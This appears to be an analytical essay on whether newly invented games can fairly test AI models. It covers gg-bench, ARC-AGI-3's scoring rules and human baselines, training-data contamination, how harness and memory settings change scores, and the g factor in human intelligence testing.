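*Learning to Play* traces the idea of generating games automatically to Pell's work in 1992. Verma and colleagues used this idea to make their benchmark, gg-bench. OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, wrote a thousand rulebooks for two-player games, wrote each game as a Python program, and described what each numbered move meant, all for $1,162.

Verma and colleagues also trained an opponent for each game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves, receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learns to choose moves that earn higher rewards. The opponent played against random moves for the first quarter of its million training steps, then against earlier versions of itself. In the actual matches, it also simulated 100 continuations from the current position before each move.

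Only 126 of the thousand games passed the researchers' checks. The researchers discarded games that crashed or ran past 100 moves, and games with too many possible moves for training, such as word games. To check that each opponent was beatable, they saved four versions of it during training, had these play one another, and kept the game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time. The losing version became the language models' opponent. In the games that were kept, the winning versions beat it 91% of the time on average.

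Each language model then played every game 30 times. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are now history.

| Model | Trained to reason at length first | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | no | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | yes | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 32.5% |
| o1 | yes | 36.3% |

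Models that reasoned before moving won three to five times as often as those that named a move immediately. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually failed by losing the game and seldom by making an illegal move. Even o1 planned poorly at times. In a game called Cross Over, it traded pieces in the middle of the track, left its own end undefended, and never moved one of its pieces.

A win rate of 36% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would win. The opponents are designed to be beatable, and may be much stronger in some games than in others. The researchers checked the programs against the rulebooks by playing ten of the 126 games, and found no errors. The selection favoured games that are easy to program. Number games rose from 20% of the original thousand to 37% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%.

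The evidence that the games are new is weaker than the evidence that they work. Verma and colleagues ran the game programs through a plagiarism detector, which gives identical programs a similarity of 1. The typical game had a similarity of 0.41 to its closest match, compared with 0.72 for a sample of plagiarised code. But the detector compared the games only with one another, not with older games. In one game, Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. They cannot claim a square next to one already claimed, and a player who cannot move loses. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. This strategy is standard in puzzle books, so a model that has read about it has very little to work out.

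Since o1 wrote the games, they may also suit the way o1 plays. It had the highest win rate, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error. The choice of model does affect the quality and variety of the games. When GPT-4o wrote a thousand, only ten passed the checks, and eight of those were nearly identical versions of noughts and crosses. Verma and colleagues take this as a sign that better models will write better games, so that testers can replace the set once models master it.

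### Judging board games before playing them

Testers can also measure a player's first impression of a game. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Katherine Collins and her colleagues described their 121 variants of noughts and crosses to more than 450 people. Without playing first, about 20 people per game answered each of two questions: how a match was likely to end and how much fun it would be. The researchers asked language models the same questions 20 times per game.

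The researchers measured agreement with R², which is 1 if one set of judgments perfectly predicts how another varies from game to game, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. When they split the human judges into two halves, the halves' predictions of the outcome agreed at 0.82, which is a sensible ceiling for any model. The best reasoning models came close to this ceiling. Models that answered immediately were much further off, and their judgments were more like one another's than like people's.

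For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the outcome under perfect play. People's predictions matched these estimates at 0.62, those of OpenAI's o3 at 0.71, and those of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, at 0.82. Yet GPT-5 agreed with people less than o3 did. People judging an unfamiliar game expect ordinary players, who make mistakes, so a model that correctly predicts the result of perfect play will disagree with them. Reasoning models were again generally closer to people when judging how fun the games were, but a more advanced model wasn't always closer than its predecessor.

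The older models did badly when they answered immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 0.31 against perfect play, while simulating matches between two players who move at random scores 0.39. Familiarity with noughts and crosses was evidently not enough to judge its variants. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes worked through a match move by move but relied more on other methods, such as analogies with other games. Analogies work well for variants, so these games are better evidence of careful reasoning about changed rules than of an ability to handle something completely unfamiliar.

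### Watching a player work out the rules

In a 2025 proposal, Ying, who also worked on AI GAMESTORE, and his colleagues reserve the term "novel games" for games whose rules, objects or goals are hidden at first or change during play. New levels and small variations do not qualify. To do well, a player must build a "world model", an internal picture of what the game contains and what causes what, and revise it as evidence comes in. Ying and his colleagues think that testers should look beyond whether a player wins.

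They describe this learning with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Omega \mid e) \propto P(e \mid \Omega)\,P(\Omega)$$

Here $\Omega$ is one account of how the game works, and $e$ is what the player has seen. $P(\Omega)$ is how plausible the account was before the player saw $e$, given what the player already knew about games and the world. $P(e \mid \Omega)$ is how likely $e$ would be if the account were true. Multiplying the two for each account, then scaling the products so that they add up to 1, gives the plausibility of each account after the evidence.

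Suppose the player's figure vanishes when it steps on a red square on its tenth move. The player considers two explanations: red squares are deadly (plausibility 0.6), or time runs out after ten moves (0.4). Both predicted this, so their plausibilities don't change. A good player then tests them by avoiding red squares for eleven moves. If the figure survives, the player can rule out the time limit and conclude that red squares are deadly. Ying and colleagues call this "planning to learn", since the player uses moves to get information instead of getting nearer the exit.

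The proposal includes three kinds of measurement. A tester can count how many attempts a player needs to reach the level of an average person. A tester can also map where the player goes, as Tsividis and colleagues did in 2021, when they found that people headed for informative parts of a game while a standard learning network wandered widely. Finally, a tester can examine the world model itself, by analysing the network's inner workings or by asking a language model to state the rules. Asking is easy but can mislead, since a model might state a rule correctly and then make moves that don't take it into account. The proposal acknowledges that measuring the quality of a world model directly is still difficult, and that some systems might adapt well without having one.

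*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 43 small grid worlds. The player explores each world freely, without a goal, and only then gets tasks: predicting a hidden part of a scene, noticing that a rule has changed, and planning how to reach a result. The 517 human participants came close to the best possible scores, while the five leading models, all from 2025, did worse in every world and on every type of task. People also spent a larger share of their actions than the models did on resetting the world, which lets a player repeat an experiment from a known starting point. By September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had reported that a newer model, helped by OpenAI's own memory features, needed fewer moves than the typical person on most levels of a different set of games with hidden rules.

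### How newness wears off

The best-known way for a test to stop being new is contamination, which means that its tasks or close copies of them are in a model's training data. The usual sign is a sharp drop in performance on tasks published after the model was trained, as happened with GPT-4 on coding problems. With games, the copies may be walkthroughs, discussions or recorded matches. A public game then requires little ability, as the ARC Prize Foundation showed by releasing a program that replays human players' moves and scores 100% on all 25 of the foundation's public games.

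Keeping games private prevents most of this, but not all. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the game to the developer's computers, where someone could record it. It therefore tests such models on one set of 55 private games and keeps a second set of 55, shared with very few partners, for a competition.

Keeping a test secret does not stop a developer from training a model on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this for the foundation's earlier benchmarks, grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. A language model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them. A program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, almost any puzzle in the secret test will closely resemble one the model has practised, so the model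 no longer has to work out much for itself, even though no test puzzle has leaked.

Some developers openly train on generated puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winner of the 2025 competition used them heavily and solved 24% of the private test, ahead of 17% for the runner-up. The winner also kept training its model on each test puzzle's own examples during the test, so its score wasn't due to generated puzzles alone.

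For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. The puzzles are grids of digits, which the foundation displays to people as colours using a fixed code. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, it sent only the digits and did not mention the benchmark's name or any colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", and both colours were correct. Someone who knew the ten colours but not the code would guess both correctly one time in 90.

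The model must therefore have seen material about these puzzles in training, often enough to recognise them from their format. But the colour code is public, so the model could have learned it from ordinary web pages, and the remark doesn't show that it had seen private puzzles or practised on generated ones. When ARC Prize (2025) first published this evidence, it said that it did not know whether the exposure was deliberate or how much the exposure had raised the score. A tester could find out more by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols. If the score fell sharply, much of it had depended on recognising the format.

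The foundation responded by making its private games unlike its public ones, so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less. On its official leaderboard, it also tries to discount gains from training aimed at its games. It can do this only partly, because outsiders can't inspect how a company trained its model.

Ying and colleagues expect every game to become familiar eventually and recommend a process that keeps producing new ones. But if the generator is public, as gg-bench's is, a developer can use it to produce practice games as easily as a tester can use it to produce tests. Ying and colleagues do not discuss this weakness.

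### Comparing games by the length of their solutions

To keep its games distinct, the ARC Prize Foundation compares the programs that solve them. Two games are probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The idea is that the joint program is shorter because it exploits something the games have in common.

In a hypothetical game called Lanterns, the player pushes lamps onto squares of matching colour. In another, called Ferries, the player pushes boats into docks of matching shape. A programmer solves each game with 200 lines of code, then notices that both consist of pushing things to matching places and writes a 190-line program that solves both. This program is 52.5% shorter than the combined 400 lines of the separate solutions, so Ferries is the same game as Lanterns with a different appearance, and the studio should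 drop one of them.

Now suppose a current carries every boat one square downstream after each turn. The two solutions still share 150 lines for finding routes, but each also has 50 lines of its own. The joint program has 250 lines, which is 37.5% shorter than the 400 lines of the two separate solutions, so the pair passes.

The example also shows how lenient the test is. When the separate solutions are equally long, a pair fails only if a program no longer than either solution can handle both games. The test therefore catches games that differ only in their pictures but passes closely related games. A model that had practised on Lanterns would already have three-quarters of the code for the new Ferries. The foundation calls the test practical and uses it only to identify games that are too similar. That is a fair use, since passing the test doesn't prove that a game is new. Nobody can run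 the test against everything a language model has read.

### Whether anything is wholly new

A sceptic can object that no game is wholly new to anyone. People who try the foundation's games already know that objects persist and that unsupported things fall, and many have played video games for years. The foundation tries to limit this advantage by following Chollet's advice to exclude language and learned symbols, including conventions such as green for "go". Even so, regular players of video games will recognise some features of its games, which have levels that start with an easy one and, in at least one game, give the player three lives.

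The selection of games also favours people. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten testers could finish it, and Ying and colleagues want games that people find intuitive. They do this to find out whether machines can adapt to a world made by and for people. But a model may fail such a game because it lacks human expectations rather than because it has a general inability to learn.

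Language models have read about more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, but this head start does not always help them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models and found that they kept mistaking unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other classics. One model thought a game about combining keys was Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted moves testing ideas from the wrong game. A model can therefore score low because its knowledge of other games misled it, not only because it lacked knowledge.

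A new game can also be turned into a familiar task. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model translate the rules and some sample matches into a Python program, which a conventional search method then used to choose moves. They tested this on ten games, four of them invented for the study, and it matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. Although the invented games were new, language models have been trained extensively on turning descriptions into code.

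The objection shows that newness is relative to the player and comes in degrees. A player who has seen a walkthrough has far less to work out than one who knows only that objects persist. The second premise is therefore too simple, since making a new game ensures little more than that the system hasn't seen that exact game. Whether the system was prepared for it also depends on what the developers trained it on, which they rarely disclose in full.

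Testers can partly get around this problem by measuring how performance changes as games become less like known ones, as Verma and colleagues suggest. A model might play noughts and crosses perfectly, play worse when three in a row loses, and fail when it must discover the rules. If people declined much less across the same games, the model depended on preparation more than they did. Preparation would be a much weaker explanation for the success of a model that declined no more than people.

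## ARC-AGI-3: how new games are scored and what models have scored

The third premise of the argument for new games is that a score reflects the model and not the software it plays through. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of puzzle games, is a good test of this because the foundation has run the same model on the same games through different software. When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, the leading language models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one of the private sets through the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% on the same games through software that used OpenAI's own memory features.

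### The games and the people who tested them

Each of the 135 games has several levels. The player has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell of the 64-by-64 grid. Since there are no instructions, the first level is a deliberately easy introduction. Later levels add rules and combine them with the earlier ones.

In cd82, one of the 25 public games, the player has a container of paint and must reproduce a picture shown in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another pours the paint. The player has to find out what the keys do, guess that the picture in the corner is the target, and plan a series of turns and pours that will copy it. (The foundation identifies games by four characters so that their names give nothing away.)

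The foundation also checked that luck wouldn't be enough to beat a game. It had a program make a million random moves and required that the program never beat a level after the first. First levels are easier to beat by luck. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that members of the public tested the games in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, were asked to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. They could restart the level they were on but could not go back to earlier ones. Altogether, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

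This is what the foundation means when it says people can solve 100% of the games. The claim is true, but not everyone who tried a game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35. The private games are harder for both people and machines, so the typical person probably finishes fewer of those.

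### How the score works

The foundation scores efficiency, and it counts only moves. A player can think for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. For each level that the model finishes, the level score is

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

where $a$ is the number of moves the model made and $h$ is the human baseline. To find the baseline, the foundation ranks everyone who finished the level by their number of moves and takes the person in the middle. If there are two people in the middle, it takes the slower one. A level that the model does not finish scores 0.

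Because the formula squares the ratio, a model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. The foundation wants to penalise players that try everything until something works. In a trial competition in 2025, the two best entries played roughly that way, and neither was a language model. The winner, a small image-processing network that learned which moves change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

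The score for a whole game is an average in which each level counts in proportion to its number:

$$E = \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels. The total score is the plain average over all the games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 moves. A model finishes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 40 moves and fails the last.

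| Level | Weight | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | 2.5 |

The game score is 2.5 divided by 15, or 16.7%. The model would have scored 80% if the score were just the share of levels finished. Even a model that played the first four levels perfectly could score at most 66.7%, because the foundation limits the game score to the weighted share of levels finished.

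The example has five levels because the paper's formula does, but the paper requires at least six levels in every game, and one public game has ten. In a six-level game, finishing only the first level at human speed earns 1/21 of the score, or 4.8%. A model that did this in one game out of ten and earned nothing else would score about 0.5% in total.

In official runs, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It argues that this hardly affects scores, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model stopped on an early level might have gone on to understand the game and play the later levels well. Later levels count for more, so the rule could lower a slow starter's score by more than the foundation's argument suggests.

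### The cap and the changes of April 2026

The 1.15 in the formula limits the credit a model can get for playing better than people, but the foundation's documents are inconsistent about the highest possible level score. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%. The paper's formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%.

The difference matters when a model makes up for one bad level with several good ones. Suppose it finishes the first four of five levels in half the human number of moves but needs twice the human number on the last. It scores 96.5% for the game by the formula, but 85% if no level can score more than 115%. The difference matters little for models that finish only a level or two.

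In the original scoring of March 2026, no level could score more than 100%, and the human baseline was stricter. It was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The foundation changed both rules in April. It had found at least one level where a player had to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong guess made it impossible to finish in the lowest number of moves. Under the old rule, one lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. The foundation had also noticed that someone could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

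Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 18 and 30 moves. The baseline would be 10 moves under the March rule and 14 under the April rule, so a model that needs 20 moves would score 25% under the March rule and 49% under the April rule. ARC Prize says the changes raised the scores of people and models across the whole benchmark by only about half a percentage point. According to its list of updates, it also released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games at the same time, so older scores on those games are not strictly comparable with newer ones.

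Even the April baseline is higher than an average person's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. To score 100%, a player must finish every level about as efficiently as the typical person who completed it, which few people would manage.

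### What the models got wrong

In the April version of the paper, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored lower than Opus 4.6, at 0.43% and 0.18%.

To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at the public games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of error. In one, the models mistook unfamiliar games for classics such as Tetris.

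The most frequent failure was identifying what a move did without working out what it was for. In the paint game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the picture, and it scored 0%.

Models also won levels without understanding them. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, and winning reinforced the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them into place. Opus 4.7 now assumed that clicking on a target filled it, and it never recovered.

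Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same but went wrong in different ways. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, Opus 4.7 recognised the mirroring by its fourth move and soon finished the first level. GPT-5.5 also mentioned the mirroring, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on any explanation. In general, Opus 4.7 committed early to a theory, which was often wrong, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it.

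These replays support part of the third premise. The models could read the grids and see the effects of their moves, so the format of the game was not the main obstacle. But GPT-5.5 may have kept reopening questions because it no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier answers. OpenAI later found that the foundation's software was discarding the private reasoning of OpenAI's models after every move.

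### From 7.8% to Astra

Scores rose quickly in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and about two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 finished five games that no model had finished before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. It translated problems into algebra and, unprompted, wrote equations for reflections. The foundation attributed the improvement to better logical reasoning.

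GPT-6 Astra took this further in September. ARC Prize found that Astra, in its notes to itself, turned each game into compact symbolic rules. Astra devised the notation while playing. One note in the game wa30 reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means that on turn 5 the player is at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours and the steps give the order in which to lengthen or shorten the mechanisms.

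Astra recorded what each control did in a form it could use to calculate its next moves, which is close to the opposite of what Opus 4.7 did in the paint game. ARC Prize picked these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how often Astra reasoned this way. But Astra's efficiency suggests its rules were usually right. At its highest reasoning setting and with OpenAI's memory features, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

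The foundation had predicted that models might learn to finish the games but would need many more moves than people to explore them. It now says that a model instead either fails to learn a game or learns it and then plays about as efficiently as people do.

### A harness that helped in one game and not in another

The foundation originally published official scores only for models that played without extra tools or strategies. It reasoned that a real AGI would not need engineers to prepare it for each new kind of task, just as the people at the testing centre needed no preparation.

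It supported this policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all the public games. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write small Python programs to search the record of its earlier moves and screens. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% either way.

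The foundation concluded that the model could read the grids and reply in the required format, since it used the same format when it scored 97.1%. This follows from the result. The foundation also concluded that specially engineered harnesses are no use for measuring progress towards AGI, because their benefits don't carry over from games the engineers have seen to games they haven't.

The example does not support that second conclusion well. The Duke team worked with ls20, ft09 and vc33 and had seen neither tr87 nor bp35, so the benefit carried over to at least one unseen game. People also found bp35 harder than tr87. Only two of the 14 people who tried bp35 finished it, compared with six of the 12 who tried tr87. Perhaps Opus 4.6 could reason well enough to play tr87 once it could look up what had happened earlier, but could not manage bp35 with any amount of help. In that case, the score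 of 0% without the harness understated what the model could do.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI made a similar complaint in July about how its own models were tested. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed the game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8%. Its researchers looked at the recordings and found two features of the official software that made it hard for the model to learn during a game.

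OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply. The official software kept the replies, which included brief notes, but discarded the private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves but not the thoughts and plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part, so in a long game the model could no longer see its early discoveries. That limit fits only about 42 grids of 4,096 cells, even at one character per cell.

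OpenAI changed both features. With "retained reasoning", the model keeps its earlier private reasoning, and with "compaction", it summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of losing the beginning. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's own products. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Since the model and the games were the same, the increase is good evidence that the official software had been lowering the model's score.

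The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's figure is for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for Opus 5, so the scores do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better. With the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. The official comparison may also have been unfair. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

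Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied that he rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. Comparisons between models become less even if companies offer different settings, but Chollet considers this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

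His rule guards against engineers solving part of the game and the model getting the credit, which is the most serious threat to the third premise. But whether equipment is allowed depends more on where it came from than on what it does. The Duke harness and OpenAI's compaction both help a model use a long history, but the harness is ruled out because researchers built it for these games, while compaction is allowed because OpenAI built it for general use. The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from specially built harnesses would end up inside commercial models, where they would count as part of the model.

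### Two scores for one model

In September, the foundation began to publish two kinds of score. In its "Standard harness", every model plays through the same minimal software and decides which notes to carry forward. In its "Provider Adapter harness", a model can also use the memory features that its own developer designed. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much it reasons:

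| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning off and the adapter on beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the Standard harness, the amount of reasoning mattered a lot, probably because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct it every turn. ARC Prize doesn't explain why no reasoning did better there than a little. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

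Reports of Astra's progress often compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW notes that these scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in two months, and the harness alone can't explain it.

Other models also have two very different scores, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports from the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

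| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The right-hand figures match ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is therefore only inferred to be an adapter score, because its Standard score is lower. Faisal's account is the only source for the Standard scores of the three later models. If those scores are correct, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter, so the choice of harness changes the ranking.

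The third premise is therefore false if it means that a score depends on the model alone. Every score also depends on the software around the model, because a model can't play without some way of keeping track of the game, and even the foundation's minimal software was a choice. A weaker version of the premise is still true. The adapter contains no rules, goals or strategies for any game, so Astra had to work these out itself, and its 99.9% should not be credited to an engineer who knew the answers. However, scores from either harness can't show whether a company trained its model on similar games beforehand.

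The third premise is less secure for entries in the foundation's public competition, because entrants can build whatever they like for these games. Faisal reports that the research company Tufa Labs won this year's competition with 72.56%. That score measures Tufa Labs' engineering and its models together, and it comes from private games reserved for the competition. Some recent language models still do poorly on the games. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%.

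### Whether the comparison with people is fair

ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information. They did receive the same instructions, but their memory differs. The human testers had no paper and could not run programs, whereas models in the Standard harness can write notes. However, GPT-5.6 Sol loses its train of thought after each move, unlike a person. To put people in the same position, ARC Prize would have to replace the player after each move with someone new, who gets a file of past screens and a few notes from the last player. Most people would find even simple games difficult in those conditions.

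The adapter removes that handicap, but it gives the model some advantages over people. The model gets the grid as exact values, so it can refer to a cell by its coordinates, and a written summary can preserve details that a person would forget. People, however, see the grid as a picture, so they notice objects and movements immediately. The adapter still seems fairer than the Standard harness for comparisons with human learning, because people normally remember their own reasoning while playing a game. The Standard harness is better suited to comparing models from different companies, and the foundation uses it for that purpose.

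A harness that lets the model run code is harder to justify in a comparison with people. ARC Prize also tested Astra in one such harness, PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no similar tools.

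The comparison also depends on how hard people tried to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had a reason to finish quickly but little reason to use fewer moves. Some restarted levels to improve their efficiency anyway. If most people didn't try to save moves, part of Astra's advantage over the baseline comes from how they were paid. Astra was not told that moves counted either, but developers may train models to avoid wasted steps in general.

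Moves are also only one of the resources a learner uses. Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed, but at a much higher price. If the $18,817 for its best run covered 55 games, the run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize estimates that a human tester cost $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the two organisations conclude

OpenAI concludes from the episode that a benchmark score always measures a model together with less visible choices about software and settings, and that testers should use the settings customers use. On this view, the low scores of early July resulted partly from the test setup, and a model's best general-purpose configuration shows its abilities most accurately.

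ARC Prize agrees that such scores are worth reporting and calls Astra's results a major milestone. The foundation considers that Astra has met the standard it set at launch, which was to match human efficiency on unfamiliar games, but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation does not think they represent the complexity of the real world.

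In April, the foundation presented the gap between people and models on these games as evidence that AGI had not arrived, and in September it declined to treat the closing of that gap as evidence that it had. These positions are consistent because the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. Failing at these games therefore rules out AGI, but a system could master them and still not learn other skills as efficiently as people do. The foundation also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. According to Faisal, it now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas.

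## Whether results on games extend to other tasks

A language model's score on a puzzle game matters only if it is evidence about something else, since nobody needs to push boxes onto marked squares in daily life. The fourth premise of the argument for new games is that results on a sample of games carry over to other new tasks. Psychologists have to justify a similar step, because intelligence tests also consist of unusual puzzles. They have a good justification for people, based on a pattern in human test scores, and researchers have begun to check whether language models fit the same pattern.

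### Why a few tests can stand for many in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than other people to be good at mental arithmetic and picture puzzles. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research that has found this pattern across many populations and cultures. Spearman explained the pattern by a single underlying quantity, g, for general intelligence.

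To estimate g, a researcher gives many people the same tests and converts each score into a number of standard deviations above or below the average. The researcher then looks for the one weighted total that captures as much as possible of the differences among people:

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_j z_j$$

Here $K$ is the number of tests, $z_j$ is a person's standing on test $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that test. Tests that correlate most strongly with the others get the largest weights. Statisticians call this total the first principal component, and it is one common way to calculate the g factor.

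The share of the variation that the total captures depends on how strongly the tests agree. If every pair of tests has the same correlation $r$, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The first principal component of ten tests would explain 10% of the variance in scores if the tests were uncorrelated, and 46% if every pair correlated at 0.4. The second figure is within the 40% to 60% that Krakauer reports as typical for people.

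Because of this agreement, a few tests can be used in place of many. In one study that Krakauer cites, independently constructed sets of tests gave g scores that correlated above 0.95, even though the sets were meant to measure different abilities. The choice of tests therefore matters little, as long as they are varied. The scores also help predict how well people do in education and at work, and even their health.

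Psychologists disagree about why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Spearman thought that one capacity, a kind of mental energy, contributes to success on every test. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on a different selection of many small abilities, and that these selections would overlap enough for the scores to correlate. Others think that abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. For example, reading builds vocabulary, which makes reading easier. Researchers can predict one score from another without settling this question, because the prediction relies only on the correlation.

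But the pattern describes differences among people. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but that isn't evidence that it has a large vocabulary. Arithmetic skill predicts vocabulary among people because they acquire both in similar ways, with similar brains and schooling.

### Video games as intelligence tests for people

Spearman also held that any mental task reflects g to some degree, so many different tasks could measure it. Psychologists call this the "indifference of the indicator". If so, video games should work as intelligence tests. Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues tested this in a supervised laboratory for *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)* (2015). According to The Daily Dot, 188 college students played 12 video games and took 11 intelligence tests. The researchers extracted one general factor from the games and another from the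 tests, and found that the two were very strongly related.

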